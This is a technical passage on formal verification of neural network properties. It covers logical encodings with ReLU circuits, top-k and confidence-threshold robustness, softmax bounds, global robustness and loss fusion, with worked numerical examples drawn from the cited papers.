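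Shriver's newer tool, Agate, entered the 2026 competition. According to its description in the report by Ladner and colleagues, it combines a network and a specification, such as a VNN-LIB 2.0 file, into one model that expresses whether a counterexample exists. The transformation resembles DNNF's but merges all the subproblems. The report does not give the construction, but one exact method is to take the minimum of the sums. For DroNet, min(s1, s2) is positive exactly when neither kind of failure occurs. Agate then runs a simple attack in parallel with interval bounds that use input splitting. When it entered the competition, its parser did not accept strict inequalities.

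### Sums and flips

Afzal, Akshay and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Reasoning About Confidence and Automated Verification of Neural Networks*, also build on sums of ReLUs, but they compile a nested formula without multiplying it out. VNN-LIB allows arbitrary combinations of linear constraints, but most fast verifiers are tuned for a single "and" or a single "or". Afzal and colleagues append layers to the network because changing a verifier's code for each new kind of property is slow and error-prone.

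A sum of ReLUs can stand for either connective, but truth looks different in each case. For an "and" of conditions g ≤ 0, a sum of zero means true. For an "or" of conditions g > 0, a positive sum means true. The output of an "and" therefore cannot feed straight into an "or". Afzal and colleagues insert an operation they call a flip, which subtracts a signal v from a constant b:

flip(b, v) = b − v.

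A low signal becomes a high one and the reverse, so each connective receives its inputs in the form it needs.

The construction starts from the negated output condition, with every "not" pushed inwards until only inequalities of the form g ≤ 0 remain, joined by "and" and "or". It gives each part of this formula a signal v and compares it with a small positive number η that the user chooses:

| Part of the negated condition | Signal v | If the part is true |
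|---|---|---|
| g ≤ 0, directly inside an "or" | g + η | v ≤ η |
| g ≤ 0, directly inside an "and" | −g + η | v ≥ η |
| "and" of k parts | sum of ReLU(η(1 + 1/k) − v_i) | v ≤ η |
| "or" of k parts | sum of ReLU(2η − v_i) | v ≥ η |

The constants ensure that the last column is correct. Inside an "and", a true part has v_i ≥ η, so its ReLU adds at most η/k, and k true parts add at most η in total. Inside an "or", a single true part has v_i ≤ η, so its ReLU alone adds at least η.

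The verifier has to prove that, over the whole input region, the final signal stays below η if the outermost connective is an "or", or above η if it is an "and". By the soundness theorem, either proof establishes the original property, because a real counterexample would make the negated condition true and push the signal to η or past it. Strict inequalities use the same circuit and change only whether the final comparison is "less than" or "at most".

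The circuit has one ReLU for every part of the formula except the outermost, so its size grows linearly with the formula. It has one layer of ReLUs for each level of nesting. The max/min encoding uses fewer ReLUs, but it needs several layers for a wide "or", while the flip construction needs one.

For the two compound rows, the last column of the table holds in only one direction. An "and" with one false part can still have a signal below η if its other parts contribute less than their share. The parts of an "or" can still add up to η when all of them are slightly false. The circuit can therefore signal a violation where there is none. This error comes from the encoding, so it would remain even if the verifier computed every bound perfectly.

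### An example with η = 0.2

Afzal and colleagues illustrate the circuit with a network whose property fails if

(y1 + y2 ≤ 0 and y2 ≤ 0) or (y1 − y3 ≤ 0 and y3 ≤ 2).

The scores here can take any value and have nothing to do with the running example. Each "and" has two parts, so its constant is 0.2 · (1 + 1/2) = 0.3. The constant for the "or" is 0.4. After simplification the signals are:

- first "and": v1 = ReLU(y1 + y2 + 0.1) + ReLU(y2 + 0.1)
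- second "and": v2 = ReLU(y1 − y3 + 0.1) + ReLU(y3 − 1.9)
- output: ReLU(0.4 − v1) + ReLU(0.4 − v2)

An output of 0.2 or more counts as a violation. At the scores (−1.05, 0.05, −5), the calculation goes as follows:

1. y1 + y2 is −1, so the first ReLU gives 0. The next gives 0.05 + 0.1 = 0.15, and v1 is 0.15.
2. y1 − y3 is 3.95, so v2 is 4.05 + 0 = 4.05.
3. The output is 0.25 + 0 = 0.25, which counts as a violation.

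But the property holds at this point. The first "and" is false because y2 is 0.05, above its limit of 0, and the second is false because y1 − y3 is far above zero.

The max/min encoding of the same property is

F = min(max(y1 + y2, y2), max(y1 − y3, y3 − 2)),

and it is positive where the property holds. The two encodings compare as follows:

| Scores (y1, y2, y3) | F | Circuit output | Property | Circuit's verdict |
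|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 0) | 1 | 0 | holds | no violation |
| (−1, −0.5, −5) | −0.5 | 0.4 | fails | violation |
| (−1.05, 0.05, −5) | 0.05 | 0.25 | holds | violation |
| (−0.3, 0.2, 2.2) | 0.2 | 0.2 | holds | violation |

The circuit needs six ReLUs for this formula, and F needs three.

### How wrong a reported violation can be

Afzal and colleagues prove that the error is small if the negated condition is an "or" of "and"s, as it is here. Whenever the circuit signals a violation, all the inequalities in at least one "and" hold to within 2η, which is 0.4 when η = 0.2.

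The proof works backwards through the circuit. With k "and"s, an output of at least η means that one of them contributes at least η/k, so its signal is at most (2 − 1/k)η. If that "and" has n parts, no single ReLU in it can exceed this amount, and solving for g gives

g ≤ (2 − 1/k − 1/n)η.

In the example, k and n are both 2 and the limit is η, which is 0.2. The last row of the table reaches the limit, with y2 at 0.2 instead of 0 and y3 at 2.2 instead of 2.

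Afzal and colleagues state without proof that a similar theorem holds for the reverse arrangement, an "and" of "or"s, but it follows from the same backward calculation. If there are k "or"s with n inequalities each, a signalled violation means that every "or" contains an inequality with g ≤ (1 − 1/(kn))η, so the error is below η.

With one more level of nesting, the guarantee disappears. Suppose the negated condition is an "or" of two "and"s, each of which joins two "or"s. At some input, one "or" in each "and" holds comfortably, while every inequality in the other fails by 10. With η = 0.2 the calculation is:

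1. The failed "or" has signal 0 and adds 0.3 to its "and". The other "or" adds nothing, so each "and" has signal 0.3.
2. Each "and" adds 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1 to the output.
3. The output is 0.2, which counts as a violation.

The condition is false by a margin of 10, and the margin could equally be 10,000. A smaller η does not help, because every number in the calculation shrinks with it. Proofs remain valid for such formulas, but a violation that the circuit signals may be far from any real one. All the properties that Afzal and colleagues test have at most two levels, so this problem does not affect their results. Users with deeper formulas can avoid it by using max and min, or by multiplying out until two levels remain.

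In their experiments, Afzal and colleagues set η to 0.0001, which limits the error to 0.0002. They advise making η as small as possible without going below the solver's numerical precision. The user can also check any counterexample by running the original network on it and evaluating the original condition. If the counterexample is false, the property is still undecided.

### Top-k robustness

Ordinary robustness can be too strict for a classifier with many similar classes. *Relaxing Local Robustness* (Leino and Fredrikson, 2021) gives the example of satellite images that each have one label, even though an image labelled "highway" often also shows farmland or a river. It would be acceptable for a small change to the image to move the answer from "highway" to "annual crop", but "forest" would be an error. A network they trained for ordinary robustness could not certify 39% of the highway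 images. A network trained for one of the weaker properties below certified 72% of those images.

Their definitions use the set F^k(x), which contains the k classes with the highest scores at x (more if there are ties). For a given image x:

- **Top-k robustness:** every nearby image x′ has the same top-k set, F^k(x′) = F^k(x).
- **Relaxed top-K robustness:** for every nearby x′ there is some k from 1 to K with F^k(x′) = F^k(x).
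- **Affinity robustness:** for every nearby x′ there is some k with F^k(x′) = F^k(x), and the classes in that set all belong to one group that the user has declared acceptable to confuse.

A network can be robust in the ordinary sense without being top-k robust, as the running example shows. Class 1 has the highest score everywhere in the box, so the network is robust in the ordinary sense. But at x = 0.5 the scores are 1, 0.5 and 0, so the top-2 set consists of classes 1 and 2, while at x = −0.5 they are 1, 0 and 0.5, so the set consists of classes 1 and 3. The network is therefore not top-2 robust.

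Top-k robustness can be expressed using only "and". With m classes, the top-k set stays the same if each of the k classes in it outscores each of the m − k classes outside it. This gives k(m − k) margins, and the specification matrix has one row for each. The matrix has 2 · 8 = 16 rows for ten classes and k = 2, and 4,975 rows for 1,000 classes and k = 5.

Afzal and colleagues write the negation of the top-k condition as an "or" of inequalities y_i > y_j, where j is in the top-k set. Their printed formula lets i be any other class, so a swap between first and second place would count as a violation. Both their proof and their count of k(m − k) inequalities require i to be outside the top-k set, so a user who copies the formula has to add that restriction.

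### Keeping one class in the top k

A user may care only that the correct class stays among the top k, regardless of which other classes are there. Leino and Fredrikson mention this condition but don't pursue it, because it requires knowing the correct class and they also want a guarantee for unlabelled images. The condition is the natural choice for a labelled test set.

Class c is in the top k if fewer than k rival classes outscore it. Written as a formula, this requires c to score at least as high as at least one rival in every group of k rivals. With ten classes and k = 2, there are 36 such groups, and each adds a two-way "or" to the formula. With 1,000 classes and k = 5, there are about 8 trillion groups.

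Appended layers can avoid this list. The condition holds exactly when the k-th smallest margin between c and its rivals is at least zero, and a network can find that margin by sorting. One ReLU is enough to compute both the smaller and the larger of two margins. One pass of comparisons through the margins finds the smallest, the next pass through the rest finds the second smallest, and so on. For the top five of 1,000 classes, five passes use 998 + 997 + 996 + 995 + 994 = 4,980 ReLUs. This arrangement is very deep, and sorting in parallel reduces the depth but requires more comparisons.

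### Relaxed top-k and affinity

Relaxed top-K robustness is an "or" of "and"s. For ten classes and K = 2, either the 9 margins for k = 1 must all be positive, or the 16 margins for k = 2 must be. There are several ways to compile this:

- The max/min encoding takes the smaller of each set of margins and then the larger of the two results, which needs 24 ReLUs.
- The flip construction starts from the negation, an "and" of two "or"s, and needs 27.
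- Multiplying out pairs every margin of the first set with every margin of the second and gives 9 · 16 = 144 two-way "or"s. The verifier can prove them one at a time, and each needs only one ReLU.

With K = 3 the last option grows to 9 · 16 · 21 = 3,024 three-way "or"s.

For K = 2, however, the condition can be written without any "or". If the classes are numbered by their rank at the original image, relaxed top-2 robustness means only that class 1 outscores each of classes 3 to 10. When it does so at a nearby image, either class 1 also outscores class 2 and is still the winner, or class 2 scores at least as high as class 1 and the two still form the top-2 set. Conversely, class 1 outscores classes 3 to 10 whenever the top-1 or the top-2 set is unchanged. Eight rows of a specification matrix can therefore replace the 144 "or"s. Afzal and colleagues use K = 2 in their experiments, so a matrix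 could have expressed their relaxed top-k properties exactly. From K = 3 onwards the "or" is needed, because the ranking 3, 1, 9 at a nearby image breaks the condition even though class 1 still outscores every class from 4 up.

The definition also leaves the user to choose whether k can differ from one nearby image to the next. As written, it can. But Leino and Fredrikson explain the definition as a single set of labels that stays the same under every small change, which requires one k for the whole region. Suppose a three-class network has scores (3, 2, 1) at the original image and (3, 1, 2) and (2, 3, 1) at two nearby ones. The first nearby image keeps the top-1 set and the second keeps the top-2 set, so both satisfy the written definition, but no single k works for both.

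Their own certification method uses a single k. For each k up to K, it computes the smallest margin between the top-k classes and the rest, after subtracting the most that each margin can change within the radius, and then takes the largest result over all k. This is again a maximum of minimums, but it is computed once per image from a limit on how fast the scores can change (a Lipschitz constant), not by bound propagation. The result feeds an extra output class, which wins and so rejects the image if the result is negative. With bound propagation, a user who wants a single k can run the top-1 matrix and, if that fails, the top-2 matrix and so on. This needs no "or" either, because the user chooses k outside the network.

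Affinity robustness adds little to the encoding. The sets F^k(x) depend only on the original image, so the user can work out which values of k are allowed before verification. In Afzal and colleagues' example with handwritten digits, the acceptable groups include {1, 7, 9} and {4, 8}. If an image of a 7 has 9 as its runner-up, both k = 1 and k = 2 are allowed, and the condition is the same as relaxed top-2 robustness. If an image of a 4 has 9 as its runner-up, no group contains both digits, so only k = 1 is allowed and the property is ordinary robustness with nine rows.

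## Softmax confidence thresholds

For a classifier with m classes, the softmax function gives class t the probability

conf_t = exp(y_t) / (exp(y_1) + … + exp(y_m)).

The softmax probabilities are positive and add up to 1. Researchers call conf_t the confidence of class t, although a network with 90% confidence is not guaranteed to be right 90% of the time. A user may want to prove that the correct class keeps at least 80% confidence under small changes to the image, or that no wrong class reaches 80%. Such a condition is a threshold on one margin when there are two classes, but no specification matrix can express it exactly when there are three or more.

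### The threshold as a sum of exponentials

Dividing the numerator and denominator by exp(y_t) leaves a 1 on top, and on the bottom a 1 plus one exponential for each other class. The confidence of class t is therefore at least p exactly when

sum of exp(y_i − y_t) over the other classes ≤ 1/p − 1.

Each exponent is the negative of a margin of class t. The right-hand side is 0.25 for a threshold of 80% and about 0.053 for 95%.

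In the running example, the scores at x = 0 are 0.5, 0 and 0. Both exponentials are exp(−0.5) = 0.607 and their sum is 1.213, so the confidence for class 1 is 1/2.213 = 45.2%, its minimum. As x moves away from zero, one of the margins grows, and the confidence reaches its maximum of 54.7% at x = 1 and x = −1.

### Guarantees from score ranges and margin ranges

A verifier that has bounded the exponents can compute a guaranteed confidence directly. Wei, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification*, give the formula

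conf_t ≥ 1 / (1 + sum of exp(u_i)),

where u_i is an upper bound on y_i − y_t. The result depends heavily on where u_i comes from:

- Separate score ranges put y1 at 0.5 or more and its rivals at 1 or less. Both u_i are then 0.5, and the formula guarantees 1/(1 + 2 · 1.649) = 23.3%.
- The specification matrix bounds both margins below by 0.5. Both u_i are then −0.5, and the formula guarantees 45.2%, the true minimum.

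A better treatment of softmax cannot improve on the first figure, 23.3%, because that is already the exact minimum over the box formed by the separate score ranges. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026) prove in *Vertex-Softmax* that, for any weighted sum of softmax probabilities, a method that uses only these ranges cannot guarantee a value above the exact minimum.

Proving a minimum confidence may therefore need no appended layer at all. The user can take the lower bounds lb on the margins that compute_bounds returned earlier and add one line:

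```python
conf = 1 / (1 + torch.exp(-lb).sum(dim=1))     # 0.452
```

This works well when the margins over all rival classes are smallest at the same input, as they are at x = 0. Suppose instead that a three-class network has margins 1 + x and 1 − x. Each margin reaches 0 somewhere in the box, so the formula gives a lower bound of only 1/3 = 33.3%. But no x makes both margins 0, and the true minimum confidence is 46.8%.

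### Appending softmax or only its exponentials

To keep track of that dependence, the exponentials have to be part of the compiled network. For a threshold of 40% in the running example, 1/p − 1 is 1.5:

```python
def forward(self, x):
    y = self.net(x)
    e2 = torch.exp(y[:, 1:2] - y[:, 0:1])
    e3 = torch.exp(y[:, 2:3] - y[:, 0:1])
    return 1.5 - e2 - e3          # positive: confidence above 40%
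```

There is no encoding error, because the output is positive exactly when the confidence exceeds 40%. Both exponentials have a negative coefficient, so the backward pass needs an upper line for each. An exponential curves upwards, so its upper line is the chord between the ends of its range. For a margin between 0.5 and 1.5, the chord gives

exp(−margin) ≤ 0.607 − 0.383 · (margin − 0.5).

The two margins are h2 + 0.5 and h1 + 0.5, so F ≥ 0.287 + 0.383 · (h1 + h2). With the lower lines h1 ≥ 0 and h2 ≥ 0, the bound is 0.287, the true minimum. In the network with margins 1 + x and 1 − x, x cancels in the chord bound, which guarantees a confidence of at least 46.8%. This bound is also exact.

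To prove that a confidence stays below a threshold, the user changes the sign of F. The pass then needs a line below each exponential, and any tangent is valid. If each tangent touches at a margin of 1, the sum of the exponentials in the running example is at least 2/e ≈ 0.736, so the confidence is at most 57.6%.

Appending softmax itself and subtracting p expresses the same condition, but the verifier then also has to relax the division. Wei and colleagues describe linear bounds from earlier work on transformers that cover first the sum of exponentials q and then the reciprocal 1/q. In the running example, these bounds guarantee a confidence of only 41.7%. The bounds on the exponentials are exact at x = 0, but the tangent to 1/q is taken at q = 1.73, while the lowest confidence occurs at q = 2.21. A tangent at 2.21 would close the gap if the verifier found it, but leaving out the reciprocal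 removes the need for a tangent to 1/q.

The chord that bounds an exponential from above is very loose when the margin has a wide range. If a verifier can show only that a margin lies between −10 and 10, the chord at a margin of 5 has a height of about 5,500, while the exponential there is 0.007. Branch and bound then has to narrow the range before the bound is useful.

### Replacing the confidence with a margin

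Afzal and colleagues avoid exponentials altogether, because many solvers accept only linear constraints. Let g be the margin of class t over its strongest rival. The largest exponential in the sum is exp(−g), and none of the other m − 2 can exceed it. The sum therefore lies between exp(−g) and (m − 1) · exp(−g), which gives

1 / (1 + (m − 1) · exp(−g)) ≤ conf_t ≤ 1 / (1 + exp(−g)).

The left side describes the worst case, in which all rivals tie, and the right side describes a single rival with all others far behind. Solving each side for g gives a test:

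- If g < ln(p/(1 − p)), the confidence is below p.
- If g > ln((m − 1) · p/(1 − p)), the confidence is above p.

The first test is an "or" because it holds if any one other class scores within the cutoff of class t, so it needs the encodings of the previous section. The second test is an "and", since class t must exceed every other class's score by the cutoff, and it needs only m − 1 rows of a specification matrix with an offset.

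Both tests are sound, but an input that fails one can still satisfy the original condition. Afzal and colleagues also bound the confidence of such an input. If an input fails the first test, its confidence may be as low as 1/(1 + (m − 1)(1 − p)/p). If it fails the second, its confidence may be as high as (m − 1)p/((m − 1)p + 1 − p).

| Threshold p | Classes | Cutoff for "below p" | Confidence of a reported violation can be as low as | Cutoff for "above p" | Confidence of a reported violation can be as high as |
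|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10 | 1.39 | 30.8% | 3.58 | 97.3% |
| 95% | 10 | 2.94 | 67.9% | 5.14 | 99.4% |
| 95% | 1,000 | 2.94 | 1.9% | 9.85 | 99.99% |

The 1.9% arises when the logits of all 999 other classes are exactly 2.94 below the top class's logit. Real networks rarely produce such ties, so the usual error is probably much smaller. Running softmax on the counterexample gives its actual confidence.

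In the running example, the methods guarantee the following limits on the confidence of class 1:

| Method | At least | At most |
|---|---|---|
| Separate score ranges | 23.3% | 69.1% |
| Margin ranges | 45.2% | 69.1% |
| Appended softmax with linear bounds | 41.7% | 61.2% |
| Margin tests | 45.2% | 62.2% |
| Appended exponentials | 45.2% | 57.6% |
| True range | 45.2% | 54.7% |

### Relaxed robustness

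Ordinary robustness treats misclassifications the same whether the network's confidence is high or low. Afzal and colleagues show a picture of a horse that a network recognises with 85.64% confidence. After a small change to the picture, the network classifies it as a deer, but with only 24.13% confidence. Their relaxed robustness allows such cases. It requires that, for every nearby image, the network either gives the same answer or has a confidence below a threshold τ in the winning class.

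The encoding uses the first margin test, where δ is the cutoff ln(τ/(1 − τ)). Because the winning class isn't known in advance, the condition is an "and" of "or"s inside another "or": either every class has some other class that scores above it or within δ of it, or the original class outscores all others.

For thresholds above 50%, an equivalent but simpler formula requires that each wrong class i has some other class j with y_i < y_j + δ. Any class other than the winner passes automatically, because the winner scores at least as high and δ is positive. With ten classes, this leaves nine conditions that the verifier can prove one at a time, each an "or" of nine inequalities.

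Using exponentials removes even these "or"s. Any class with more than 50% confidence must be the winner, so when the threshold τ is above 50%, relaxed robustness means only that no wrong class reaches τ. The user can append one sum of exponentials for each wrong class and prove that each sum stays above 1/τ − 1. This encoding is exact, though wide margin ranges may make the property harder to prove.

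When the confidence threshold is 50% or less, the cutoff in the margin test is zero or negative. The winning class's margin over its strongest rival is never negative, so it cannot fall below the cutoff. The compiled property is therefore ordinary robustness, and every wrong answer violates it, however low its confidence.

### Strong robustness and smoothness

A network can also keep its answer but lose most of its confidence. In another of Afzal and colleagues' examples, the confidence in "ship" falls from 96.17% to 22.21%. Strong robustness rules this out with two thresholds. If the network classifies the original image with a confidence of at least τ1, it must give every nearby image the same class with a confidence above τ2. The user can check the τ1 condition before verification because it involves only one known image.

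The second margin test encodes the rest of the property as rows of a matrix. If τ2 is at least 1/m, the cutoff is not negative, so any image that passes the test keeps its original class. With ten classes (m = 10) and τ2 = 30%, the original class must lead every other class by more than 1.35. An image that fails the test may still have a confidence of up to 79.4%, so many reported violations could be harmless.

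The choice of τ1 also matters. Afzal and colleagues set it to the average confidence of their original images, about 57%. Every image of a handwritten digit fell below this threshold, so strong robustness held vacuously for all of them. The network classifies the examples they show correctly, but with confidences near 23%. Softmax returns 23.2% for one score of 1 and nine scores of 0, so the low confidences may reflect the scale of this network's scores more than uncertainty about the digit. Multiplying all scores by ten would leave every classification unchanged but raise that 23.2% to 99.96%.

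Smoothness requires the confidence of the original class to differ by less than τ from C, its value at the original image. Compiling this requires both margin tests, which can contradict each other. Suppose there are ten classes, C is 60%, and τ is 10 percentage points. The confidence has to stay above 50%, which the second test turns into a lead of more than 2.20, and below 70%, which the first test turns into a lead of less than 0.85. No image, including the original, can satisfy both tests.

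For the digits with confidences near 23%, a tolerance of 25 points requires a confidence below about 48%. The original class has the highest score at the original image, so the margin test cannot show that the confidence is below 50% there. The compiled condition therefore fails at that image, and a verifier will report a violation even if the confidence never changes. Evaluating the compiled condition at the original image reveals this problem before the search. The exact version with exponentials avoids the problem because it sets an upper and a lower limit on the same sum.

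### Sigmoid bounds and global robustness

The definitions above all apply only to inputs near one image. A global definition cannot require the same answer for every pair of nearby inputs, because any network that uses more than one class has such pairs on either side of a decision boundary. *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues, 2024) requires agreement only if the network's confidence on at least one of the two inputs exceeds a threshold κ. The network's answer can then change across a decision boundary if its confidence is low on both sides.

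To check this property, they compare two copies of the network and approximate softmax in each. Their bounds use the sigmoid function, Sig(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)):

Sig(g − ln(m − 1)) ≤ conf_t ≤ Sig(g).

The same two bounds lead to the margin tests. Afzal and colleagues argue in an appendix that their approximation can be tighter, but the "lower bound" in their comparison is the user's threshold, which is not a bound on softmax. Their method's real advantage is that a fixed threshold turns the sigmoid into a constant cutoff, so the solver does not have to represent the curve.

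Athavale and colleagues do represent it, in the solver Marabou, with 35 straight segments and a maximum error of 0.005. Marabou has no if-then-else, so they select the right segment with nested minimums and maximums. The printed formulas need checking before use, because the paper's lower bound has +ln(m − 1) where it needs a minus sign. In the running example at x = 0, the printed version would give a lower bound of 76.7% for a confidence of 45.2%. With two classes the error has no effect, because ln(1) is zero.

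Apart from the error in the segments, the gap between the two sigmoids can be as large as

(√(m − 1) − 1) / (√(m − 1) + 1).

The maximum gap between actual and approximate confidence is zero for two classes, 17 percentage points for three, 50 for ten and 94 for 1,000. The soundness theorem compensates by lowering the verifier's threshold, but it also assumes that the approximate confidence is above 50%. With ten classes, an actual confidence of 80% can be approximated as only about 31%, which the theorem does not cover. The method therefore suits networks with very few classes.

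Athavale and colleagues tested it on networks of up to 50 neurons. For one that predicts whether a borrower is a good credit risk, they found counterexamples to global robustness at thresholds below 70% and proved the property above 75%. They also tested fairness, meaning that changing only a sensitive attribute must not change a confident answer. For a network trained on COMPAS, a dataset about the risk of reoffending, changing a person's ethnicity could change the answer at a threshold of 99%. They proved fairness at 99.9%, which took almost three hours.

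*Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) states that such global verifiers can handle at most tens of neurons, compared with thousands for local robustness verifiers. It replaces the solver with a static analysis designed to compare two runs of a network, and reports better performance than the earlier method.

### Tighter relaxations of softmax

A user who needs softmax itself, for instance because it also occurs inside the network, can reduce the relaxation loss with better bounds. Wei and colleagues derive curved bounds that a convex optimiser can use, because the lower bounds are convex and the upper bounds are concave. One family of bounds keeps the split into a sum of exponentials and a reciprocal. The other first takes the logarithm of softmax, which leaves the log-sum-exp function (the logarithm of a sum of exponentials).

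They prove that both families are at least as tight as the linear bounds in the two-class case, and that the log-sum-exp upper bound is always the tightest of the three. At x = 1 in the running example, where the true confidence is 54.7%, the three upper bounds work out as follows:

| Upper bound | Value at x = 1 |
|---|---|
| Linear | 61.2% |
| Exponential and reciprocal | 57.2% |
| Log-sum-exp | 55.9% |

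With more than two classes, the ranking of the lower bounds can change, although log-sum-exp usually did better in the reported experiments. Bound propagation requires linear bounds, so it can use a tangent to one of these curves but not the curve itself.

Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi compute the exact minimum of the quantity required for verification, a weighted sum of probabilities, when each score varies independently within its own range. These ranges form a box, and the minimum always lies at one of its corners. K scores give 2^K corners, but only K + 1 need checking because, once the scores are sorted by weight, those with the smallest weights are set to the upper ends of their ranges and the rest to the lower ends.

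In the running example, the four candidates for the minimum of the probability of class 1 minus that of class 2 are 0.178, −0.199, −0.151 and 0.178, so the exact minimum over the box is −0.199. The network's true minimum is 0.178. As with the 23.3% above, solving softmax exactly does not remove the error from bounding each score separately.

The method was designed for attention, the part of a transformer that uses softmax to weight its inputs. On small transformers that distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi certified 77.8% of images at radius 0.03, compared with 20.3% using CROWN. With all ten digits, the share rose only from 0.1% to 1.2%.

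*Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems* (2026) describes every probability as a polynomial in a shared set of variables, plus an error term. Unlike separate ranges, this preserves information about how the probabilities depend on each other. When the verifier subtracts one probability from another, terms in the same variables can cancel, as x did in the backward pass. The paper proves that the resulting bounds on the differences are sound.

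### Loss fusion in auto_LiRPA

The same sum of exponentials appears in training. Classifiers usually learn by minimising the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the correct class's confidence. In terms of margins, this is

loss = ln(S), where S = 1 + sum of exp(−margin) over the other classes.

S is the reciprocal of the confidence. To train a network that a verifier can later prove robust, developers minimise an upper bound on this loss over the whole input region. Earlier methods bounded each margin and then inserted the lower bounds into the formula, which requires a backward pass with one row per class. Xu and colleagues instead append the exponentials and their sum to the network and run the backward pass from the single number S, a method they call loss fusion. The computation it needs for the pass no longer grows in proportion to the number of classes.

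Given the same margin ranges, the fused bound is never looser than the older one, because it replaces each exponential with its chord instead of its largest value. For margins of 1 + x and 1 − x, the bound on S falls from 3 to 2.135, and the bound on the loss from 1.10 to 0.76. In practice this is not guaranteed, because the fused version takes its margin ranges from plain intervals to save time.

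Xu and colleagues found that fusion reduced the time per epoch for a ResNeXt network on CIFAR-10 from 132.70 to 55.84 seconds and memory use from 43.68 to 18.58 gigabytes. On Tiny-ImageNet, fused training took between 2.9 and 4.8 times as long as ordinary training. Some networks could be trained there without fusion only in very small batches. With the largest batch that fitted in memory, one epoch of ResNeXt took 5,581 seconds without fusion and 119 seconds with it.

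Fusion also made this kind of training possible on a version of ImageNet with 1,000 classes and images downsized to 64 by 64 pixels. At a radius of 1/255, the verified error was 91.27%, compared with 93.87% for an earlier network trained with intervals. On CIFAR-10, at a radius of 8/255, the best network had a verified error of 66.62%, compared with 69.56% for the same architecture trained with intervals.

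An upper bound on S can also certify a finished network, since the confidence is at least 1 divided by that bound. If S stays below 2, the correct class has more than half of the probability and must win. However, the correct class can also win when S is 2 or more. In the running example, two rows of a specification matrix are enough to prove that class 1 always wins, but even an exact bound on the loss cannot prove this, because S reaches 2.213 at x = 0.

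## Conditions on inputs, physical laws and several networks

Margins, top-k sets and confidences depend only on a network's scores. Other properties compare an output with the input, with a physical law or with the output of another network. To express these properties, the user has to route the inputs past the network, write the law as arithmetic or put both networks into one graph.

### Carrying the inputs to the output

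Suppose y1 in the running example must stay above x, which the specification matrix cannot express on its own. A skip connection, which is an edge in the graph that bypasses the layers, can copy x to the output. The compiled network then returns y1, y2, y3 and x, and the row (1, 0, 0, −1) gives

F = y1 − x = |x| − x + 0.5.

The true minimum is 0.5. Subtracting separate ranges gives 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, which proves nothing. A backward pass keeps track of x in both terms and gives

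F ≥ (α1 − α2 − 1)·x + 0.5.

With α1 = 1 and α2 = 0, the terms in x cancel and the bound is exact. Standard CROWN uses slope 0 for both neurons and gives a bound of −0.5 at x = 1, so proving this property requires optimised slopes or a split.

The shift used earlier for the maximum also works here for tools that accept only plain stacks of layers. One extra neuron per layer carries x + 1, and the last layer subtracts the 1.

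LinearizeNN, a benchmark in the competition report by Ladner and colleagues, relies on a skip connection. Its network steers a taxiing aircraft from camera images. The proposers had approximated this controller with several linear models, each for its own region of states, and wanted to prove that the controller's output Y stays close to the model:

A·x + b + L ≤ Y ≤ A·x + b + U,

where L and U set the permitted error. Both limits depend on the input x, and the proposers name a limitation of VNN-LIB as their reason for copying x to the output. One more linear layer then computes the expression for each linear model.

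### Input regions that are not boxes

LinearizeNN also has layers in front of the controller. The graph's inputs are the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading error and two variables between −0.8 and 0.8 that represent changes in the surroundings. An image generator turns these four numbers into a camera image. Small ranges for the four inputs can therefore describe a set of realistic images that ranges for individual pixels could not. Another benchmark does the same with sheared handwritten digits. In both cases a proof covers only the images that the generator can produce.

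If a formula defines the region, the user can move it into the output condition, because "if A then B" means "not A, or B". Suppose a number b must be positive whenever x1 ≤ x2. The compiled network carries x1 and x2 to the end and computes

F = max(x1 − x2, b).

F is positive wherever x1 is larger than x2, so those inputs pass automatically. Elsewhere, F is positive only if b is positive. The encoding is exact, but the verifier has to bound a maximum, and it also spends time on inputs the user doesn't care about.

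The SAT ReLU benchmark restricts each input to 0 or 1. The inputs range over [0, 1], but an extra output becomes positive if any input lies strictly between 0 and 1, and a counterexample must keep that output at zero or below. Such an output can be built by summing x − ReLU(2x − 1) over the inputs, since this expression equals the smaller of x and 1 − x. The benchmark uses this restriction to encode random logic puzzles (3-SAT formulas) as networks. A few appended ReLUs per input are therefore enough to turn verification into a general search over true and false values.

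### Products, squares and sines

Many physical laws involve products of variables, which makes them nonlinear. *Verification of Non-Linear Specifications for Neural Networks* (Qin et al., 2019) extends verification to nonlinear conditions that have a convex relaxation. One example is the conservation of energy in a network that has learned how a physical system moves.

Li and colleagues give the linear bounds that alpha-beta-CROWN uses for a product. These bounds depend on the range of each factor. In the running example, y2 and y3 both lie in [0, 1], and the two upper bounds on their product are y2 and y3. Any weighted average of the two is also a valid upper bound.

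Suppose the product y2·y3 must stay below 0.6. It is in fact always zero, because one of the factors is. The bound on F = 0.6 − y2·y3 depends on the choice of upper bound:

| Upper bound on y2·y3 | Resulting bound | Lower bound on F |
|---|---|---|
| y2 | F ≥ 0.6 − (x + 1)/2 | −0.4 |
| y3 | F ≥ 0.6 − (−x + 1)/2 | −0.4 |
| (y2 + y3)/2 | F ≥ 0.6 − 0.5 | 0.1 |
| True minimum | | 0.6 |

Only the average proves the property, because its terms in x cancel. If the verifier splits the box at x = 0, one factor is zero throughout each half and the bound becomes exact.

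The power-grid benchmark ml4acopf needs sines and cosines as well. A network predicts settings for an electricity grid from the demand at each point, and the settings should obey the laws of alternating current. The prediction network contains only linear layers and ReLUs. A second part computes by how much its prediction violates each constraint, using squares, sines, cosines and sigmoids. The proposers put this part into the network because VNN-LIB has no trigonometric functions. The property file then only has to check that the violations stay within a tolerance. It covers four kinds of constraint:

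- the power entering each point of the grid matches the power leaving it
- no line carries more than its limit
- generators stay within their limits
- voltages stay within their limits

A simplified line shows why it helps to have the sine inside the graph. Suppose the line carries 2·sin(θ) units of power, where θ is the difference in voltage angle between its ends, and the network predicts 2·θ. For θ between 0.1 and 0.3, the prediction error is 2·sin(θ) − 2·θ. Over this range the sine curves downwards, so its lower line is the chord between the ends and its upper line is a tangent. With a tangent at 0.2, the results are:

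| Method | Error at least | Error at most |
|---|---|---|
| Separate ranges, then subtraction | −0.400 | 0.391 |
| Chord and tangent | −0.0090 | 0.0013 |
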